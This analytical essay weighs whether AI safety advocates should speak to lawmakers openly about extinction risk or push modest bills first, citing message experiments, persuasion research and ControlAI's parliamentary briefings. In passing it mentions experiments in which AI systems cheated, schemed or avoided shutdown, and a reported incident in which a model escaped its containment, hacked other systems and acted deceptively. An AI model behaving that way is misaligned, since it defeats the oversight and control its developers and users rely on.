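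Other organizers think the opposite about the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls extinction the movement's "least mobilising frame". Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that people were feeling present grievances, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Both views could be right if officials and the public respond to different things.

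There is also evidence that candor may not be enough. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, another page of the book's supplement, relays an AI policy adviser's report that, as of June 2025, Congress generally didn't seem to believe AI companies that said outright they were working on superintelligence, with some important exceptions. Many members apparently took it for salesmanship. An advocate with nothing to sell might do better, but would still have to overcome that disbelief.

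Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, thinks that most policymakers have never heard the argument. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he says that policy organizations worry about respectability because they wrongly treat persuasion as the bottleneck. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a similar case by counting terms in the written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI. Only one of the 1,534 submissions mentioned "takeover", and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risks. The essay says that many organizations censor themselves, but the count alone can't show this, because most groups that write to the UN about AI presumably work on other issues and had no fears about existential risk to hide.

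### Laws that solve another problem

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the remedies for different AI risks overlap a little, but doubt that governments will arrive at an adequate response to superintelligence by accident while focused on something else. In a 2023 post, Samin imagines advocates persuading a government to act on bioweapons and on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. In his scenario, OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data, while both companies keep building larger models. Although they have dealt with every problem the government raised, an AI system with its own goals soon kills everyone.

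Advocates might hope to strengthen the law before that happens. Samin points out that officials would have to listen to them again after the drafting was over, accept that a different and larger danger existed, and still want to help after learning that the advocates had been worried about it all along. Then everyone who had supported the law for its stated reasons would have to agree to change it, which Samin thinks could be especially hard. An official might have agreed to wait for the economic benefits of AI until the companies solved jailbreaks. Once jailbreaks were solved, the advocates would have to explain that the country still couldn't have the benefits, for an unrelated reason.

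He also feared that some warnings would make governments want the technology. If an advocate tells an intelligence agency that AI will soon be able to hack anything, the agency may see a reason to build that AI before an enemy does. A warning about a system that nobody can control gives governments less reason to build it, although one confident of controlling it might still race to do so.

Samin later softened his position after talking to people who work in policy. He wrote that it might be fine to use smaller risks to gain access to policymakers and then talk about extinction as well, and that with many of them it is better to start from a proposed bill. His remaining objection applies mainly to advocates who never mention extinction.

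### Limited time

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that advocates have years to lead people from familiar issues to superintelligence. In 2025 they noted that the heads of AI companies spoke of AI that outperforms human researchers within one to four years, which Yudkowsky and Soares said they could not rule out. Regulation that advanced as slowly as climate policy did, from weaker measures to carbon pricing, could arrive too late.

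A short deadline is also a reason to take whatever rules are available now. A commenter on Samin's post defended imperfect regulation with invented numbers. If there is an 80% chance that AI becomes dangerous gradually, and a strategy works half the time in that case and never otherwise, its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. That is much better than a strategy with a 5% chance whatever happens. But this assumes that imperfect rules would work half the time in the gradual case. If they worked less than about 6% of the time, the other strategy would be better. Samin's imagined law would be well below that, because it has no effect on the training of dangerous models.

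### What a partial message does to other people

In the discussion under his post, Soares listed other ways that talking only about the smaller risks can backfire. A member of Congress who has begun to worry about losing control of AI may be confused to hear experts discuss only bioweapons, and conclude that the worry was naive. Advocates may also make enemies of people who agree with them about the main danger. A senator who dislikes regulating ordinary software might support a narrow ban on superintelligence, but if he hears only about reporting duties, he will treat the advocates as opponents. Soares suspects that SB 1047 had some of this effect on national politicians.

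He also thinks the partial message uses up credibility that advocates will need later. If they talk about terrorists for a year and then announce that everyone is on track to die, an official can reasonably ask why they didn't say so before.

A mild bill can mislead even a legislator who fully trusts its backers. Soares complained that SB 1047 implied that annual safety reports could deal with the problem fairly well. The carbon tax experiments suggest that backers could probably keep such a bill and avoid misleading legislators by saying plainly how little it would do.

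In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Alfour, co-founders of the AI safety company Conjecture, described how hiding the aim hurts other advocates. Many people had told them privately that AI progress should stop, but that a stop was infeasible and calling for one would reduce their own influence. In public these people endorsed "responsible scaling policies", under which a company keeps building larger models as long as it meets safety conditions it set in advance. When Leahy and Alfour then called for a stop, listeners replied that most safety experts disagreed with them. Leahy and Alfour told people who felt limited by what was acceptable to say in public that they were themselves setting that limit.

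A commenter who had interviewed policy advocates for a grant evaluation said they worried that clumsy newcomers would "poison the well". If two inexperienced visitors make a poor case for licensing AI developers, a congressional staffer may dismiss the same idea when an established think tank proposes it six months later. The commenter thought this danger was real, but he suspected that fear of it also led advocates to press one another to sound moderate, so politicians never found out how many advocates were alarmed.

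### Why a modest bill might look suspicious

Soares's central argument is that legislators infer supporters' motives from the bill itself. If people really believed that everyone was going to die, he asks, why would they propose a bill calling for annual reports? He thinks that would seem "practically fishy", and that legislators look for another motive, such as helping large companies shut out smaller rivals.

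Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows when this inference is sound. The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. A lawmaker starts at even odds that a bill's backers are sincerely alarmed about extinction. She thinks that sincerely alarmed people would propose a modest bill with probability 0.2, and that people with other motives would do so with probability 0.6. When she sees a modest bill, her belief that the backers are sincere becomes

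(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 25%

Now suppose she knows that only modest bills pass. She will expect alarmed people to settle for one more often, so the 0.2 might become 0.5:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 45%

The modest bill hardly changes the legislator's belief about its backers, because she knows that even alarmed people often ask for less than they want. A reply to Leahy and Alfour on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more feasible. Nobody would conclude that this person doesn't care about wages. However, the gap between annual reports and a ban on superintelligence is much wider, so Soares's inference has more force than the comparison suggests. Another reply pointed to campaigners who support partial cuts in nuclear weapons without adding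 that world peace would be better. That gap is also wide, but such campaigners are usually open about their fear of nuclear war.

What backers say about the bill may therefore matter more than its strength. Suppose the lawmaker thinks that half of sincerely alarmed backers would tell her plainly that AI could kill everyone, but only a tenth of the others would. If they tell her, her belief that they are sincerely alarmed rises from 45% to about 81%. If they don't, it falls to about 32%. This calculation treats the bill and the statement as independent clues. On these numbers, advocates can ask for a modest bill and be believed, as long as they also explain what they fear.

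Warning openly of extinction is less convincing when people with other motives say the same thing. If 40% of them would also give the warning, perhaps to make their products sound powerful, hearing it raises the lawmaker's belief only to about 51%. This may be why Sacks could accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering for profit when the company talked openly about danger. An independent scientist may therefore gain more from candor than an AI company does.

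Lawmakers who doubt the backers' sincerity may still vote for the bill. A commenter on Soares's post argued that a bill's aim is nearly irrelevant compared with its direct and indirect effects, since any sensible politician knows of laws whose backers failed to foresee the full effects or denied them. For example, a lawmaker who thinks it only 25% likely that the backers are sincere might still want the incident reports.

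### Replies to Soares

One critic in the discussion thought a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, because opponents could have attacked it more easily and fewer people would have agreed that it was a step in the right direction. The critic questioned whether a stronger bill would have won over any opponents, and thought it surely would not have won over the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it.

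Soares answered that he had wanted a bill designed around the extinction threat, not the same bill with some talk of extinction and a few more restrictions. He had no strong view on whether such a bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled saying at the time that it would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he allowed that this memory could be hindsight. "Backfires" could mean that the mild bill lost votes or that it taught politicians the wrong lesson. Soares could be right about the second even if an explicit bill would have failed by more votes, but someone who mainly wanted the safety reports would have little reason to take his advice.

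The same critic argued that officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. If so, advocates who spoke frankly in 2025 benefited from a change they hadn't caused. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023. He thought that experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided shutdown had done at least as much as better capabilities, and that blunt advocates deserved credit for showing them to members of Congress. Another commenter agreed with Soares about 2025 but had met strong resistance in 2023 to printing "extinction" and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in a report. A friend of Soares who had helped draft SB 1047 likewise said that success in 2025 didn't show what would have worked two years earlier. Speaking openly may have been worse advice in 2023 than it was later, and lessons that advocates learned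 then may be out of date.

Many backers of modest bills may mean what they say. People in Washington do care about AI-assisted bioweapons. Soares asks whether these people would still want to deal with bioweapons first if everyone already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. He bets that they wouldn't. Even if he is right, this shows only that they rank superintelligence higher and chose a topic they thought would succeed. They could still care about bioweapons for their own sake.

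Some alarmed people don't want a ban in the first place. A reply to Leahy and Alfour gave rough estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe under different policies:

| Policy | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Overall estimate | 35% |
| US president orders a pause in building larger models in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulatory agency, created by law in 2024, reviews companies' safety cases | 5% |
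| A worldwide halt to AI-related progress, including chip manufacturing, for at least ten years | 3% |

A person with these beliefs can ask for a regulator without secretly wishing for a halt. The estimates also count other good things that would probably happen in a world that adopted each policy, so they don't measure the policy alone. But the regulator in the table could stop a company from building a model, which goes far beyond requiring it to file reports, and the estimates give little support to the mildest bills.

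### Whether it is wrong even if it works

Leahy and Alfour object to hiding one's views on both tactical and moral grounds. They call it a "terrible strategy", a prediction that the record of bills and meetings could disprove. They also say that people should be honest even if honesty seems to increase the chance of doom, a moral claim that successful bills could not refute. In *On lies and liars*, Alfour says of public lying that "it works, but it should be faulted". An advocate could also accept only the tactical objection, seeing nothing wrong with staying silent about extinction but speaking up because they think silence loses votes.

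The moral objection depends on what counts as lying. Leahy and Alfour count hiding one's beliefs as lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false. One reader replied that he takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention it, so most people who meet him have a false belief about his life, yet he hasn't lied to them. Another said that "mislead" would have been a fairer word. Huppert and Levine define dishonesty almost as broadly, as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others", which can include dodging. Leahy and Alfour's language is therefore less unusual if one reads "lying" as "dishonesty".

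Leaving out the iron supplements is harmless because nobody relies on hearing about them. A legislator who invites an expert to explain the dangers of AI relies on hearing the largest one, so the expert has a stronger duty to volunteer it than a parent testifying about a chatbot. The expert's duty is to give their own view, which may be less alarming than Soares's. A commenter on his post who thought the risk was closer to 25% said he couldn't honestly declare that AI development should simply stop, because many ways of stopping it could make things worse.

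Several people discussing Leahy and Alfour's essay thought that policy advocates could leave out their fear of an AI takeover but should not play it down when asked directly. One of them considered playing it down to be lying. Another offered a possible example from a Senate hearing, where a senator asked Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered, "I don't know", called it a really difficult question, and then recommended tests, audits and tracking of computing power. The commenter believed that this understated Matheny's real concern but gave no evidence of what Matheny privately thought. A third participant considered it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie, and on a subject this uncertain, an outsider can hardly tell whether such an answer is evasive.

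### The worry that extinction already gets too much attention

Some people who work on present harms think politicians hear too much about extinction. CEPS, a Brussels policy think tank, makes this case in *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024). It criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future should take priority today. Policymakers normally discount future effects, partly because they may never happen. CEPS argues that longtermists refuse to do this, and so let one remote disaster outweigh AI in hiring and health care, other threats such as climate change, and the good that AI might do.

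The discounting argument is weak against Yudkowsky and Soares because they fear a disaster within years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm ten years away keeps about three-quarters of its weight. Someone could still reply that the disaster is very unlikely, but that is a disagreement about AI rather than about how to value the future. The political argument that fear of superintelligence distracts lawmakers also has a problem. CEPS raised this worry, yet by its own account the European Union had just reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act, with concrete rules for present systems, at a time when the president of the European Commission was talking about extinction.

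Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a similar objection for AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They particularly distrust multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, because no present injustice can outweigh the result. Soares also dislikes this style of argument, at least from speakers who privately think the danger is substantial. Saying plainly that disaster is likely would at least avoid that calculation.

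They also argue that extinction is a convenient subject for AI companies, which will keep profiting as long as AI stays under control and will have no use for profits if everyone dies. Meanwhile the companies can pay for safety research and avoid responsibility for present harms. This seems a fair criticism of vague talk about distant risk, and perhaps of some mild bills. It applies much less to a ban on superintelligence, which would stop the companies from building what they say they are working on.

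Loi and colleagues think that work on present and long-term risks could in principle inform each other, but that longtermist methods will always rank extinction first. Researchers have tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Even if it doesn't, an advocate who wants AlgorithmWatch's help with an audit law may be tempted not to mention extinction. That would be risky because the group already expects people like her to put its concerns second, and learning later that she was concerned about extinction would confirm its suspicion.

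## Experiments on how people and legislators respond to different AI risks

### Extinction stories and concern about present harms

Reading about extinction from AI does not seem to make people care much less about the harms AI causes now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on this question with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject.

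The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas a distraction effect would have lowered them.

In one exception, from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). A small distraction effect is still possible, but the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment found a difference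 of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

This weakens AlgorithmWatch's worry as it applies to individual readers, but institutions could behave differently. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearing days and could devote them to extinction at the expense of discrimination, even if its members cared about discrimination as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human, likewise finds that the experiments do not show what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

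The article reports only whether reading about extinction distracts people from immediate risks. The incremental strategy depends more on whether worry about chatbots leads to worry about catastrophe. Responses from the participants who read about immediate risks could have provided evidence on that.

### Which harms move people to act

People can believe that AI might kill everyone and still do nothing about it. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial of 11 arguments about AI, each on a different harm, with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest of the 11.

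The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described plans to measure both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The index appears to score the arguments relative to one another, since a score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab put the strongest argument at the top of the scale. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, or necessarily that extinction worked a seventh as well as the environment. The order of the arguments is more informative than the distances between them. If average willingness to act ranged only from 4.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, an index that ran from the weakest argument to the strongest would stretch that half-point across its whole length.

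By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so many of them did more than report concern on a survey. But that figure combines all the groups, so it doesn't show that the argument about the environment led more people to sign than the one about extinction. If the groups were about equal, roughly 300 people read each argument. With a quarter of them signing, the rates for two arguments would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance was an unlikely explanation. Signing is also easy right after several minutes of reading about AI, and much easier than going to a town meeting.

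The lab described its results to climate campaigners in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. Job loss, which people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower than the environment. The article urges climate funders to take notice, and one of them, the Climate Emergency Fund, has given money to the lab. This funding calls for some caution about a finding that favors environmental campaigns, although the lab registered its plans in advance, which limits how much it could have adjusted the analysis afterward. The ranking may also become outdated quickly. In the week when a scandal over fake nude images from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, peaked, many more participants wrote angrily about child safety.

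Extinction also came last in an American study that used a different method. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

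A forced choice can rank messages without showing whether any works. The ranking could look the same if all 18 would have led people to write to Congress or if none would. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone might say on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The existential risk messages may also have been unusually poor, but the British trial makes that explanation less likely.

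Messages about jobs did much better in the American test than in the British one. People in the American focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw a threat to those jobs as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore feel compelling and still produce few letters to Congress.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, and they appealed particularly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An advocate who wants public support for a bill on catastrophic risk may therefore be able to talk about AI-assisted weapons rather than chatbots. But if she privately worries far more about superintelligence, she would be making the substitution that Soares objects to.

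All of these rankings might change if the experiments were repeated. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, retested three well-known ways of talking about climate change on 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuaded anyone. Research on AI messages is much newer, and few of its results have been retested.

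### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. First, people avoid reminders of their own death, and when they can't, they tend to defend what they already believe. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic even if each step follows from the last. Third, people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. A parent can imagine losing a child to suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, but nobody has experienced a machine taking over the world.

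These explanations come from earlier research in psychology, and the message test did not try to separate them. Nuclear war is a useful check on them because it is at least as deadly as most AI disasters people describe, yet *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, affected public opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people then had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of their own cities. If that is right, the lack of anything familiar to compare an AI disaster with is a bigger obstacle than the fear of death, and a real incident could partly remove that obstacle.

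Focus groups in the summer of 2026 gave some support to this idea. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script about AI. The script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe and ended with proposals for regulation. In July, the script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to justify the fear of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

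In August the script instead described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Talk of catastrophe no longer sounded like fearmongering to them. Different people took part in each round and the script changed in other ways too, such as including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so this was not an experiment. Still, it supports the hope that making companies report incidents could change minds about larger risks. It also suggests that advocates can start with present harms without hiding anything, because the same script later raised the possibility that AI by itself might threaten humanity.

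In the July round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates may therefore not need to frighten voters to win support for such rules. They might need to do so for a ban on superintelligence, which was not one of the six policies.

Stories about particular people have a similar advantage. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story about AI risk raised concern, but stories with an identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did. Extinction would have more victims than any other harm, but none of them can be identified yet.

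A frank argument about extinction may still persuade people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. The share who strongly agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction rose from 73% to 85%. Attendees had chosen to come, and 93% of them agreed at least somewhat beforehand, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The event changed their beliefs, but Social Change Lab measured willingness to act, and someone may leave such a talk convinced of the danger without knowing what to do about it.

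### Emails to state legislators

Unlike someone reading a petition, a legislator doesn't need to be angry enough to act, because voting on bills is her job. She can also question an advocate for half an hour or ask an aide to check the claims. Advocates might therefore persuade a committee on a subject that gets few signatures, and ControlAI reports success in briefing British politicians about extinction. Public opinion is still one of the things a legislator weighs.

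The main field experiment on American legislators and AI took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages, with an invitation to a webinar. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type had one version about technological competition and another about ethics. One of the stories, recounted in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

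An office counted as engaged if anyone in it clicked a link, or registered for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%, too small a difference to show that either worked better. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with a control email, 134 would have engaged with a story. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party.

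The experiment shows that emails about a present harm can get a legislator's office to look at AI, which is the first step in an incremental strategy. The emails compared only competition and ethics, so the experiment didn't test how offices respond to extinction risk. A click may also come from an aide, and it doesn't commit the legislator to a vote. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more, so the same emails might get fewer responses now that legislators see AI bills every session.

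Daniel Schiff later studied state legislators again in *How new issues become polarized*, which examines how the parties come to divide over AI. The study combined a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states with case studies of debates over AI laws, but it did not give different legislators different messages. No published experiment since 2021 seems to have randomly presented lawmakers with different AI risks and measured their responses. The carbon tax experiments, one of which included people involved in policymaking, may be the nearest substitute.

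### Small requests before large ones

The hope that one AI law will make the next easier resembles the foot-in-the-door sales technique, in which a small request comes first to make people more likely to agree to a large one. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without Pressure*, tested the technique in two experiments. In the second, they asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front yards. Only 17% of those who received just this request agreed. Among people who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject, 76% agreed, even though a different person made the second request.

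Later studies found much smaller effects. In 1983 Beaman and colleagues combined fifteen years of research on the technique and found mixed results, with some studies finding the opposite effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis by Dillard and colleagues, put the correlation between the small first request and later agreement at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agree overall, that means roughly 58% agree after a small request and 42% without one. The technique worked only for requests that would benefit other people or society. The delay between the two requests did not matter, which is mildly encouraging for advocates who may have to wait years between bills.

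The meta-analysis *Influences of past moral behavior* (2024) also found that a good deed led to more good deeds only in foot-in-the-door studies with requests of this kind, where the average effect was a little under half a standard deviation. The researchers could not readily explain their overall pattern of results with any current theory, so it is hard to predict what would happen in a setting as different as a legislature.

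Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that several psychological processes operate at once. A legislator who votes to require AI incident reports may start to see herself as someone who takes AI seriously, and so vote for audits too. But she may also resent the pressure to go further, a response psychologists call reactance. She would presumably resent it more if she discovered that the first bill was always meant to lead to further regulation, but the research on small requests does not test that.

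In the door-in-the-face technique, someone first asks for something the other person will refuse, then asks for the smaller thing they hope to get. An advocate might ask for a ban on superintelligence and then propose a reporting bill. Dillard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between using the technique and getting agreement, about the same as for starting with a small request, but only if the second request followed quickly. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* found correlations of 0.14 for what people said they would do and 0.08 for what they did. Unlike the foot in the door, this technique is a way to get the smaller request, but the results give some reason to think that an advocate can state a large aim openly and still win a modest bill.

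Low-balling, in which a person agrees to something and then learns that the terms are more demanding, resembles a concealed aim more closely. Burger and Caputo (2015) combined the published studies and found that people agreed more often than if they had heard the full terms at the start. The technique worked best when people had agreed in public and the added burden was small. Legislators do vote in public, and going from safety reports to audited safety reports might count as a small increase, but going from reports to a ban would not. Also, a customer who accepts a higher price may not think the seller lied.

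A law differs from a favor in other ways. The householder with the sign decided alone and within minutes, while a legislator has to deal with colleagues, party leaders, donors and companies that lobbied against the first bill and will lobby harder against the second. Many members who voted for the first bill may have left by the second vote. But a law can produce incident reports and a trained agency, which might make a stronger law more likely even without any psychological effect.

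### An experiment on discovering a hidden aim

None of these experiments tests what happens when people discover that a bill's backers had another reason for wanting it, and no published study of AI policy seems to have done so. However, in his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who opposes much AI regulation, responded to a large British message study with much the same findings as Social Change Lab's. He wrote that he respected the honesty of people who sincerely feared extinction, but was concerned about organizations that surveyed the public for whatever would turn it against AI. Ng already disagreed with these groups, so his letter can't show that they lost a supporter, but it does suggest that published message tests can give opponents evidence for the hidden-aim criticism.

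One experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) has part of the design needed to test the hidden-aim criticism, though it was run for another purpose. Some participants received a general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views. Others received the warning and were also told the chatbot's specific motives. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of knowing the motives. A test of the criticism would also have to vary how people learned about them.

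In a hypothetical experiment, state legislators and their aides all read about the same modest bill, which requires AI companies to assess risks to children and publish their safety plans. The bill's backers are an invented group that mainly fears extinction. Every participant reads the group's statement, then a news report about it. The percentages are made up.

| Participants | The group's statement | The news report | Support for the bill |
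|---|---|---|---|
| Never told | The bill protects children | Says nothing about extinction | 60% |
| Told by the press | The bill protects children | Reveals that the group mainly fears extinction | 45% |
| Told by the group | The bill protects children, and the group mainly fears extinction | Repeats what the group said | 55% |

Support is 15 points lower when the press reveals the fear than when nobody mentions it. Of those 15 points, 5 reflect dislike of the aim itself, because support falls by that much even when the group is open about it. The other 10 are the penalty for hiding the aim, since participants learn the same thing about the group's motives whether the group or the press discloses them. A researcher who attributed all 15 points to concealment might overestimate how severely lawmakers punish it.

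An advocate who cared only about votes for this bill could then calculate whether hiding the aim would win more support. If the chance of discovery is *q*, expected support is 60 − 15*q* when the group hides its aim and 55 when it doesn't, so hiding it wins more support if *q* is below one-third. The chance might well be higher in a statehouse with curious reporters and hostile lobbyists. The calculation also leaves out the moral objection and any harm to the group's next bill.

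The researchers could measure that harm by asking participants whether they would meet the group again and whether they would support a stronger bill from it. They could ask the same about an unrelated group that also fears extinction, since advocates worry that one group's actions could damage the others' credibility. To test whether a modest bill makes people distrust its backers, as Soares suspects, they could give some participants a bill that bans superintelligence instead and ask everyone how sincere the backers seem.

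Finding enough lawmakers would be the hardest part. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point penalty, the researchers would need about 390 people in each row of the table, or nearly 1,200 in all. With the 129 legislators who answered Schiff's later survey, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 points. They would probably have to recruit aides and local officials too, and check whether they respond the way legislators do.

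An email experiment could reach far more offices, as Schiff and Schiff's did. A real group that wants to address both present harms and catastrophic risk could mention extinction in a random half of its emails and compare how many offices in each half agreed to a meeting. Every email could be truthful, and the result would show whether openness about extinction makes offices more or less willing to meet. It would not show how lawmakers react when they learn that a group hid its aim. Testing that with a real bill would require researchers to deceive lawmakers and then leak the truth, so it is more defensible to use an invented bill and explain this to participants afterward.

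## What advocates report from private meetings with lawmakers

Nobody has run that experiment, so most of what outsiders know about lawmakers' reactions to talk of extinction comes from advocates who have met them. These advocates often wanted something from their readers. Soares told his best-known story in a post that asked people to order his book. Green-Lowe, then head of the Center for AI Policy, described his meetings in an appeal for donations to keep the group open. Even honest advocates may remember the good meetings best, or credit their own approach for them.

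### Briefing Parliament about extinction

ControlAI, the campaign group that Alfour advises, has published the most detail about its meetings. It wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence and talks openly to lawmakers about extinction. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Eight more meetings were with staff only.

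García Martínez first looked for politicians interested in AI. That was slow, so the group began writing to parliamentarians it had no connection with, and kept writing until they answered. Each briefing took about 45 minutes. García Martínez opened by showing the parliamentarians the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and letting them read the names under it, rather than by simply claiming that AI might kill everyone. A listener would ask how, and a stranger from a campaign group has little authority to answer. Some were surprised to find the heads of the AI companies among the signatories, and one or two remarked on Bill Gates.

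That raised the question of why the people building AI were worried. García Martínez explained that engineers train a modern AI system on data rather than writing it line by line, so even its developers understand little of how it works. Other material included experiments in which models schemed against their instructions, and a comparison with bridges, drugs and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public uses them.

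Most of the parliamentarians knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot, and their small staffs had no time to study it. The parliamentarians welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions". Several said technology companies usually lobbied them about AI's benefits. Among those with doubts, one staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones", and one parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous.

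The harms of social media helped some parliamentarians see why they should prepare for more powerful AI. Others concluded that a country unable to remove suicide videos from the internet had no hope of managing a much harder problem like AI. Supporters of the incremental strategy rely on present harms to motivate lawmakers, but harms that the law has failed to fix can also discourage them.

One in three of the lawmakers publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledged the concern about extinction and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. García Martínez trusts this figure more than lawmakers' compliments, because they are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. People had wrongly told the group at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording, and advocates who avoid the word "extinction" often rely on the same prediction. García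 Martínez tells anyone who believes in the risk that "you are not doing anyone any favours by concealing that fact".

### What the signatures commit lawmakers to

By May 5, 2026, British supporters numbered 125, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They declare the conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

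ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, and about 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. That rate leaves out people who signed without a meeting. If each of 160 meetings was with a different politician who had yet to sign, about 78 of the 125 signatures followed a briefing and the other 47 came in some other way, such as by email. The briefings may therefore have persuaded fewer people than the 125 who signed.

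The text is also milder than ControlAI's goal. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They themselves say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A lawmaker can sign without personally predicting extinction or asking for a ban, and a Labour MP who signs is supporting something a Labour government had already promised.

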